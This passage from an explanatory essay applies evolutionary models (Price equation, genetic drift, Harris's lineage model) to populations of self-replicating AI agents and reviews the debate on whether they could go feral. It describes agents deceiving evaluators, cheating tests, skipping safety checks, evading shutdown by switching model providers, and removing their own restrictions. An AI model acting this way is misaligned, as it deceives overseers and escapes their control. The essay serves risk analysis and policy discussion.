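Here w̄ is the average of w over all agents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if agents with a high z tend to leave more successors. Δz is the average difference in z between an agent's successors and the agent, and E[ ] is an average over all agents. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes during inheritance.

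The equation follows from counting each agent's successors. An agent with w successors contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so the new average is E[w(z + Δz)]/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ and substituting Cov(w, z) = E[wz] − w̄z̄ gives the two terms. The equation is always true, but using it to make predictions requires measuring or assuming w and Δz.

If the trait is fitness itself and successors inherit it unchanged, the second term disappears and the covariance becomes a variance:

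change in average fitness = Var(w)/w̄

Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it rises until only the fittest variant is left. This result is a version of Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection.

### A population that changes while its agents do not

Suppose a careful variant has a 1% chance of a harmful act per task and grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation. A risky variant has a 10% chance and grows by a factor of 1.2, perhaps because it skips checks and finishes sooner. At first, 1% of agents are risky, and all successors are exact copies.

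| Generation | Share of risky agents | Average chance of a harmful act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 44% | 5.0% |
| 75 | 87% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 98% | 9.9% |

These shares depend only on the ratio of the two growth factors, so the average risk would rise just as fast if an operator kept the population size constant by stopping agents at random.

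The change is slow at first because selection depends on variation, and a population that is 99% careful has very little. In the first generation, the covariance term of the Price equation adds only 0.008 percentage points to the average risk. When the two variants are equally common, after about 53 generations, it adds 0.2 points per generation. One in 24 of the risky variant's successors would then have to turn out careful to cancel that increase.

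Average fitness also rises from 1.101 to 1.144 over the first 50 generations, as Fisher's theorem requires. An operator who monitored only growth or output would see a modest improvement while the rate of harmful acts more than quadrupled.

A safety test of the founders does not cover this change. If the operator accepted an average risk of up to 2%, the founders would pass, but the population would exceed the limit in generation 29, which would be within a month if a generation lasted a day. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes the same problem for unauthorised copying, where selection can push a population's average rate above a certified limit even though each agent's own rate stays fixed.

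Testing more founders would help somewhat, but a random sample of 100 would still miss the risky variant 37% of the time. Testing each variant separately would be better, because selection among existing variants cannot raise the average above the rate of the worst one, which is 10% here. This limit no longer applies once successors can differ from their parents, since a new variant may be worse than any founder.

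### When chance decides

The table describes a large population, where luck averages out. In a small population, a variant can take over by chance, a process that biologists call genetic drift. A model that the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958 gives the odds. One agent at a time leaves a successor, which replaces another agent chosen at random, so the population stays at N. Faster-growing variants are more likely to supply the successor. If r is the ratio of a variant's growth factor to its rival's, the chance that a variant with a single agent eventually takes over is

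(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

or 1/N if the two grow equally fast. The table gives this chance for a single risky agent.

| Agents in the population | Risky variant grows faster (1.2 against 1.1) | Equal growth | Risky variant grows more slowly (1.1 against 1.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14% | 10% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 1% | 0.0015% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

In a population of ten agents, a risky variant with a reproductive disadvantage still takes over about one time in 15. A variant with an advantage usually dies out too, as do most lineages that start from a single individual in a branching process.

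According to Cadotte, the expected long-run rate in a finite population depends on the probability that the higher-risk variant takes over. A population of 100 with one risky agent has an 8.3% chance of ending at a 10% risk per task and otherwise ends at 1%, so the expected risk is 1.75%. A forecast that ignored chance would be 10%. A population of 10,000 with 100 risky agents has the same starting share, but the risky variant almost always takes over.

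Operators can create small populations without meaning to. If 1% of a service's agents carry a risky variant and an operator restarts the service from ten agents chosen at random, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten carries it. In that case, the variant's share jumps to at least 10%.

### Agents that design their successors

Fisher's theorem requires successors to inherit fitness unchanged. When successors often differ from their parents, the variant that produces the most of them may be outcompeted. Suppose a fragile agent leaves 1.5 successors on average, of which 40% don't work, while a sturdier one leaves 1.2, of which 5% don't work. The fragile lineage shrinks by 10% per generation and the sturdier one grows by 14%. Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

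An AI system that designs its successor could make far larger changes in one generation than a mutation does, and it would make them deliberately rather than at random. Harris therefore replaces the biologist's fixed set of types with an infinite tree of programs. Each program has a probability of proposing each possible successor, and a line of descent never returns to an earlier program. People cannot control what a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its successors receive. This allocation is the program's fitness. They might base it on how well the program does other work, or on their judgement after talking to it.

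A program's immediate fitness may be a poor guide to the long-run success of its lineage. Harris measures that success with the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the size of a program's lineage after t generations, starting from 1, the exponent is the value that

Z(t)^(1/t)

approaches as t grows, provided that it settles down. For example, suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. A's lineage is three times as large after one generation, but B's overtakes it in the fourth and makes up 93% of the total after ten. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

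A descendant's exponent, which measures the long-run potential of its lineage, can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. If every program has a well-defined exponent, any lineage whose exponent falls below that of the first program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

Harris shows that fitness need not rise even if people always give more computing power to better programs. In the simplest example, each program proposes only one successor, which is worse than itself. People can choose only among the designs that programs propose, so fitness may fall towards zero.

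### The locked-copy condition

Harris assumes that every program has at least some fixed chance η of proposing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, this assumption guarantees that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value and that almost all of the population ends up close to it.

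This works because the population can no longer lose a good design. Suppose a program with a fitness of 1.2 has a 10% chance of proposing a locked copy and otherwise proposes worse programs, whose fitness stays at 1. The locked copies start as 10% of the next generation, make up half of the population 12 generations later, and reach 96% after 30 generations. A smaller η would delay this but not change the final result.

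Locked copies therefore eventually take over, and almost none of the surviving programs still redesign themselves. The result also fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a program may then be so successful that its descendants outnumber all earlier locked copies, even if most of those descendants are useless. With η at 10%, nearly 90% of the population could have zero fitness at certain times, however high the average fitness was.

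The guarantee is weaker if every program has at least a chance η of producing a successor as fit as itself, but that successor need not be locked. Average fitness may then keep rising and falling, but its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 10%, this lower bound is only a tenth of the maximum.

### When deceiving evaluators pays

A fit program is useful to people only if its evaluators reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving its evaluators. Successors inherit the two traits independently. If the locked-copy condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, selection drives both traits to their highest reachable values, because a program that lacks either one is less fit than it could be.

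A small fitness advantage from deception would compound over generations. If two equally capable designs have a fitness of 1.10, but one gains another 0.02 by exaggerating its results, it will outnumber the honest design by about six to one after 100 generations. Deception does not reduce capability in Harris's model, but in practice it might. A design that got 1.05 from capability and 0.10 from deception would still outcompete an honest design that got 1.10 from capability, and people would end up with a less useful system.

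Harris tentatively proposes that people allocate computing power according to objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. A program would then get no extra computing power for being good at charming or misleading people.

Programs can cheat on objective tests too. Harris concedes this, and claims only that such tests might remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a developer who used test scores to choose which agents to copy could have favoured the best cheats. Those agents also tried to deceive a grader that did not exist, so agents may still attempt deception when there are no human judges.

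In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that the reward for deception exists in current systems, arguing that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future propagation. This may be true of a single finished model, but it would not hold where people's impressions of one system determine how much computing power its successors get, as in Harris's example.

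Harris's results are theorems about a simplified model, and no experiment has tested them on AI systems. Programs in the model do not communicate, respond to one another or combine their code, and they do not adapt their designs to what people do. Real developers often merge and reuse code, so lineages can join as well as split. The model also tracks average lineage sizes and leaves out random variation, which matters in small populations.

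### Lineages that developers select

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a working example of agents that modify their successors. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent and an archive in which to keep its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, the system did the following:

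- It chose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that had high scores and few existing children.
- The parent studied records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its code.
- The new agent attempted a set of programming problems and joined the archive if it worked and could still edit code.

The share of problems the agents solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software repositories, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another test, Polyglot. All the agents in the SWE-bench experiment used the same language model, so the inherited differences were in the code around it. Improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Many of these gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the best descendant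 solved 59.5%.

Both inheritance and the archive contributed to progress. Progress soon tapered off when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications. When they kept only the latest working agent, a bad change made later improvements harder. The archive is somewhat like Harris's locked copies because it keeps good designs available even if their successors are worse.

The experiment also supports his distinction between immediate and long-run success. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage early. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of the productivity of clades, meaning an agent and its descendants. This measure resembles the lineage exponent,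 although developers apply it to a practical search over a limited number of rounds.

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets all three conditions for selection, but people wrote the rule for which agents reproduce, and the agents could not change it. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments, did not deploy them for real software development, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that newer systems, such as Hyperagents, also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them, which leaves less of the process fixed by human design.

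Selection by developers can still change traits that nobody intended to select. If 10% of agents skip safety checks but 15% of the top scorers do, copying the top scorers raises the trait's share to 15% in one generation. The Price equation applies whether a trait causes success or merely accompanies it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

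Adding safety to the score would help with common failures more than with rare ones. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because evaluators of complex systems have to rely on outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. The most promising agents in the SWE-bench experiment faced 200 problems. An agent that did something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks would have a 98% chance of completing 200 tasks without incident.

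### Selection with no one choosing

Müller and colleagues distinguish breeding, in which people control reproduction, from an ecosystem in which AI systems evolve without that control. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich compare developers' choices to domesticating animals, and argue that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents exert more control over it.

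Some projects have tried to give agents more control over their own reproduction. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that its developers ran on an Ethereum test network in 2022 and called a first step toward creating artificial agents that live for themselves. The program shows that software can copy itself on such a network, which is only part of what evolution requires.

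Spore.fun comes closer to a deployed evolving population. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that each agent has a cryptocurrency token and can produce two children when the total value of its tokens reaches a set threshold. Unsuccessful agents drop out. But people collectively breed these agents, even though no single developer is in charge. They choose which tokens to buy, and the holders of a parent's tokens vote on its children's characteristics.

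The replication experiments don't demonstrate evolution either. Palisade's agents made chains of copies, but in its run across four countries each agent passed on the original prompt unchanged, so selection had no inherited differences in instructions to act on. Zhou and Freeman's agents could inherit notes, which might supply such differences. In the Hugging Face incident, agents copied one another's ideas, but OpenAI decided how many agents to start. Useful ideas may have spread more than useless ones on the message board without any agent leaving more successors.

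None of these cases shows a deployed population evolving without anyone doing the selecting. Even Müller and colleagues, who want immediate regulation, write that the self-replication seen so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution". They think it could later allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Cadotte points out that to establish that selection had occurred, researchers would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. A growing number of agents would not be enough. Researchers would need records of which agent started which and what each one inherited, and they would have to rule out chance. If a variant's share rose from 10% to 14% in one generation, chance could easily explain the rise in a population of 100, where random sampling typically shifts the share by about three percentage points. In a population of 10,000, the typical shift is 0.3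 points, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Even then, the variant might have spread because it started on a network with weak defences. Comparing the same variants on several networks would help separate inherited advantages from local ones. An operator could make this comparison using its own agents' records, but investigators of an unauthorised population would probably have only fragments of its ancestry records.

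Regulators face a related problem because they might want to act before anyone has proof. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem without measurable thresholds. They propose that risk assessments examine both the model and the whole system around it. The same model might be unable to evolve in a service that writes new instructions for every agent, but able to evolve in a service where agents write their successors' instructions and compete for computing power.

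## Where AI replication differs from biological replication

Most of the growth and selection models in the earlier sections come from biology and assume things about organisms that are often untrue of AI agents. The table lists the main differences.

| How agents differ from most organisms | Assumption that changes | Effect on aggregate risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software can copy files exactly | Copying produces mutations | Slows adaptation but preserves shared flaws |
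| Agents can pass on what they learned | Successors inherit only what their parents inherited | Usually raises it, because adaptation is faster |
| Designed changes can be large | Successors closely resemble their parents | Can raise or lower it, and makes tests of parents less informative |
| Unrelated agents can exchange traits | Traits pass only from parent to successor | Usually raises it |
| Copies start fully trained | New members need time to mature | Raises it, because growth is faster |
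| Files survive in storage | A population that reaches zero is gone for good | Raises it for unauthorised agents, but lets operators restore a safe version |
| Many agents may depend on one supplier | Agents stop one at a time | Makes growth easier to stop but simultaneous failure more likely |

### Copying errors

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how much genetic information a population can preserve. Suppose a genome has L sites, and copying gets each one wrong with probability u. The chance of an exact copy is

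Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

Now suppose that one version of the genome leaves σ times as many offspring as any other. Only a fraction Q of its offspring are exact copies, so that version persists only if σQ is greater than 1, which means that u must be below about

ln σ / L

The error threshold is the highest copying error rate at which selection can keep the best version of a genome in the population. For a genome of 10,000 sites whose best version reproduces ten times as fast as the others, the threshold is ln 10 / 10,000, or about 2.3 errors per 10,000 sites. Below the threshold, if copying errors never recreate the best version, its share of the population settles at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1), where σ is its reproductive advantage (here, 10) and Q is the probability of copying the whole genome without error.

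| Average errors per copy of 10,000 sites | Chance of an exact copy | Final share of the best version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 37% | 30% |
| 2 | 14% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 0% |

Above the error threshold, the population may survive, but it loses its best version because errors accumulate faster than selection removes them. A genome ten times as long would have to be copied about ten times as accurately to stay below the threshold.

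According to *The Selfish Machine*, the basic machinery for copying DNA makes about one error per 100,000 sites, and proofreading and repair reduce this to at most about one in ten billion per generation in organisms such as plants and animals. At that lower rate, a copy of the 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's tests, which is about 950 billion bits, would contain about 95 wrong bits. Ordinary software can catch such errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and copy the file again if the copy's checksum differs from the original's. A copy whose checksum matches is almost certainly exact, so the hundredth generation can be as good as the first, and the error threshold sets no practical limit on the size of a model.

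If copies are always exact, selection can only act on the variants present at the start. Boudry and Friederich therefore class most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Exact copying lowers risk in one way, since a population without new variants cannot evolve a way around a patch. But it also preserves every flaw, so the failure correlation ρ does not fall over generations.

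Copying can introduce errors when a neural network does it. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained small networks to reproduce their own genetic code while also doing a classification task that determined how many offspring they had. Over 6,000 generations, the networks' copying mistakes supplied enough variation for a population of 1,000 to adapt, and the mutation rate also evolved. An AI agent might make similar mistakes if it passes on a summary of its notes, but not if it copies its files with a standard command.

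### Where variation comes from instead

Agents can vary without copying errors, because they or their users edit their instructions and they add to their notes as they work. *Personality self-replicators* estimates that the files distinguishing one agent from another in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, total about 50 kilobytes. Adding a line to these files or to the agent's history counts as a mutation. Such agents can change a great deal and still work, whereas most mutations that affect an organism's fitness reduce it.

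Compression is another source of variation. To fit a model onto a smaller machine, an agent might store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This would cut the file to about a quarter of its size but slightly alter most of the weights. Copies of the compressed file would again be exact, so they would all have the same altered weights. A safety test of the original model would not fully cover the compressed one.

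An agent that rents its model can also change when the provider replaces that model. Every agent using the model then changes at once, whatever its lineage. This change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes during inheritance, so a sudden shift in a population's behaviour may not result from selection.

A version of the error threshold still applies to edited traits. If a trait makes a lineage grow 20% faster than its rivals, it persists only if more than 1/1.2, or about 83%, of successors keep it. Agents that carelessly rewrite their instructions in every generation could lose an advantage as fast as selection spreads it. They could lose a safety rule in the same way, and selection would not restore the rule if breaking it helped them multiply.

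### Learned, designed and borrowed traits

AI agents can pass on what they learn by giving their notes to their successors. Organisms mostly can't pass on acquired characteristics through their genes, although the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought they could. An agent that finds a way past a login page can give every successor the method, so the population can improve within one generation, without waiting for less successful agents to die out.

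Useful methods can spread even faster when unrelated agents share them. Suppose one agent in 1,000 discovers a method that makes its lineage grow 10% faster. If the method passes only to successors, it takes about 72 generations to reach half the population. If each agent that knows the method also tells one randomly chosen agent per generation, the method reaches more than half the population in ten generations, even without a growth advantage.

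Bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages, and AI agents might acquire code in a similar way. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion by Müller and colleagues that a language model could work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides it. By contrast, Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when innovations pass freely between lineages, because success no longer depends on descent. Both can be right, since sharing weakens selection among agents but strengthens it among methods. A method that agents readily copy could spread even if it made them less likely to survive.

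Designed changes can also be much larger than mutations, as in Harris's model. Large random changes would almost always break a program, but a designer can anticipate some of the effects of a change. Designed changes could make a population safer if the designer wanted that and tested the result. But a population could also acquire a harmful trait in one step, whereas breeders who see aggression increase gradually have many chances to respond.

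### Fully trained copies and stored ones

A copy of an agent can work as soon as it starts, whereas a human child takes years to become useful. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in one human lifetime. At the 30–60 minutes per copy that Palisade measured, 80 years would allow 0.7 to 1.4 million generations. At 28 hours per copy, the fastest estimate for television boxes, 80 years would allow about 25,000. Even at the slower rate, defenders would have much less time to respond than animal breeders have.

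An agent's files can sit on a disk without running, much as plants and bacteria can survive bad periods as seeds or spores. The branching models treat a population of zero as permanently extinct, but a stored copy could restart it. This would matter most for a variant that grows quickly but occasionally loses every running copy. A person, another agent or a scheduled program would still have to start the stored copy, and its methods may be out of date by then.

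A shutdown can be incomplete, as it was for Emotet, a family of conventional malware. According to *Personality self-replicators*, law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Storage can also help operators, who can keep a tested version of an agent and return to it if later versions misbehave.

### One supplier for many agents

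If an AI company finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts, it can correct the model for every agent that uses it, or withdraw the model altogether, whereas no farmer can change the genes of every plant in a country overnight. The growth models assume that agents stop at a steady rate, but a withdrawal stops every agent that uses the model at once.

Suppose a flaw causes each of 10,000 agents to do something harmful once every 1,000 days on average. Together they cause about ten harmful acts a day. If the company hosts the model and corrects it after one day, the flaw causes about ten harmful acts. If it has released the weights, every owner has to install the corrected version. If 95% do so after 20 days on average, their agents cause about 190 harmful acts before the correction. The remaining 500 agents cause about one every two days for as long as they run.

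Central control also makes the supplier a single point of failure. A faulty correction, or a malicious update from an attacker who has broken into the company, reaches every agent as fast as a good correction. If hospitals and banks depend on the model, even a justified withdrawal could do serious harm. Released weights avoid this dependence because owners can keep using an old version when an update goes wrong, but nobody can recall the weights.

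A supplier also has limited control over unauthorised agents because, according to *Personality self-replicators*, they could switch to another company's model or an open one, or disguise their requests. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 unauthorised agents can switch. When the supplier closes their accounts, only those 100 agents remain. If their number doubles every three days, there will be 10,000 again after about 20 days, all able to switch, and closing the same kind of account will no longer stop any of them. Withdrawing access therefore works best if suppliers act together and before many agents have learned to switch.

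### Clonal crops

Farmers grow potatoes by planting tubers or pieces of them, so all the plants of one variety are clones. By the 1840s, many of Ireland's poor depended on a single variety, the Lumper, which had little resistance to potato blight. The blight arrived in 1845 and destroyed much of the crop over several years. About a million people died in the famine, and at least as many emigrated. Uniformity helps explain why the crop failed so widely, but poverty and the British government's response also contributed to the mass death that followed. If a population of AI agents failed, the harm would likewise depend on how much people relied on it and what alternatives they had.

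The US corn blight of 1970 is closer to the case of different agents built on one model. The hybrid plants had varied genes, but about 85% of the country's hybrid seed shared one component, Texas cytoplasm. It kept plants from producing fertile pollen, which saved seed companies from having to pay workers to remove the tassels by hand. It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of leaf blight, and the country lost about 15% of its corn. A grower who planted several brands of seed might still have had no protection, just as an operator who buys agents from several vendors might find that they all use the same model.

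Seed companies recovered quickly because they still had seed without the vulnerable component. An AI operator could keep a second model ready, even if it normally used only the better one. Correcting the software could be faster still, whereas a farmer cannot repair a plant in the field. But a faulty agent may keep acting and do damage elsewhere, while a blighted plant only dies. If the agents run an open-weight model, an attacker can also privately test thousands of inputs on it and use only the one that works.

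Hendrycks compares variety among AI agents to planting several kinds of seed, which reduces the chance that one disease destroys the whole field. Variety would protect a hospital's agents in the same way, but it would also make it harder for defenders to eliminate an unwanted population of agents with a single patch.

### Why identical copies may not share aims

Biologists explain much of the cooperation among relatives with a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours a tendency to help others if

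r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is usually 0.5, and for clones in a varied population it is 1. It might seem to follow that agents with identical weights would make large sacrifices for one another.

But Hamilton's rule predicts which inherited tendencies will spread over many generations, and it does not imply that identical individuals will automatically want to help each other. Newly started AI copies have no history of selection for helping one another. Their aims come from their training and instructions, and copies with conflicting instructions may sabotage one another, as they did in Anthropic's experiment.

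Relatedness in Hamilton's rule also depends on the trait in question and on the rest of the population. It measures how much more likely a recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the tendency to help. If every agent has the same weights, helping another agent gives those weights no advantage over any competitor. The tendency to help may also come from an agent's notes rather than its weights. Relatedness for that trait then depends on whether agents share notes, so two agents with identical weights may be unrelated, and two that use different models may be closely related.

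Suppose that helping leaves an agent with 0.1 fewer successors and the recipient with 0.3 more. The tendency to help spreads if helpers only help agents with the same notes (r = 1), because 0.3 is greater than 0.1. If they help agents at random, r is about zero and the tendency declines. It also declines at r = 0.25, because the weighted benefit is 0.075, which is less than 0.1. A self-replicating population could evolve cooperation if its members mostly helped their own successors or could recognise others with the same notes. Cooperation would make the population harder to remove and would not protect people, because the agents would be helping each other.

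### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks argues that competition will shape AI systems in ways their developers do not want. Companies and governments will adopt the systems that perform best, and some harmful traits improve performance. For example, an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. He calls such traits selfish if they help an agent's information spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. His argument does not require agents to copy themselves, since a company that imitates a rival's successful design also passes on that design's traits.

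Boudry and Friederich accept that this process may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that it will generally produce selfish agents. They compare it to domestication, in which people control reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. They have also bred dogs to fight, so Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed lethal AI systems while fully controlling their reproduction.

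They also argue that market competition need not reward danger. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it and accidents were expensive. They acknowledge that AI has more uses than aircraft and can fail in more ways, and that developers understand less about how it works. Breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes, although some of their crops unexpectedly became poisonous.

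*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive instead of domineering, and that the greater danger is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy would still be an aggregate risk, since millions of copies might reinforce their users' unrealistic beliefs in much the same way.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), are more worried about a shift from breeding to an uncontrolled ecosystem. They cite a contained example of such an ecosystem called Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites that nobody had designed.

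Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. They argue that farmers mostly select traits that don't affect their control over an animal, such as the taste of its milk, while AI developers select for greater cognitive ability, which may reduce their control. Boudry, who quotes them at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs became far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill and a drive for power can be separate, but a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may be able to run code and send messages.

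Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about open-weight models. They argue that when many people can copy and modify a model, the process looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares these people to the many independent breeders who produced different kinds of dog, and expects their varied preferences to make any one harmful type of model less likely to dominate. That depends on whether their preferences differ. Competing US seed companies nearly all chose Texas cytoplasm because it saved labour, and AI companies might all prefer agents that work faster by skipping checks.

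The Price equation helps show when each side would be right. Hendrycks is right about a harmful trait if agents with it leave more successors, even when people do all the selecting. Boudry and Friederich are right if people notice the trait and reject enough of the agents with it. Suppose the trait raises growth by 20%. Developers can then stop it from spreading by rejecting more than one in six agents that have it in each generation, provided they reject no harmless agents. That should be easy if the trait shows up in ordinary use. But if the trait is a rare flaw that a 200-task test misses 98% of the time, as in the previous section, its share of the population rises from 1% to half in about 28 generations.

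Müller and colleagues raised this problem of judging systems by their outward behaviour, and Boudry answered that animal breeders had judged animals the same way until recently. That is a good reply for common traits, but breeders could not reliably select against rare ones either.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the argument that an agent might hide selfish aims to avoid rejection, but they object that it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. The objection is weaker against accidental deception, which Harris's model rewards whether or not a design has any aims.

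Both sides agree that agents would be dangerous if they escaped human control and competed to reproduce, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". A reader commenting on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them. Escaped agents might also stay docile at first, and exact copying could preserve that docility longer than in dogs. But an attacker can train refusals out of an open-weight model before releasing it, and agents could remove restrictions from their own instructions.

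Müller and colleagues warn that incomplete control measures would favour agents that can evade them, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks some agents will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and defenders, with neither side winning permanently, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. These comparisons offer some reassurance about human extinction but much less about smaller disasters, because a parasite can do serious damage without wiping out its host, as potato blight did.

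Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues. They disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues consider the replication experiments evidence that uncontrolled evolution could begin soon, and argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. Boudry objects that such precaution ignores the benefits lost by giving up a useful technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. His objection is stronger against broad limits on AI than against this ban, because the ban would give up much less.
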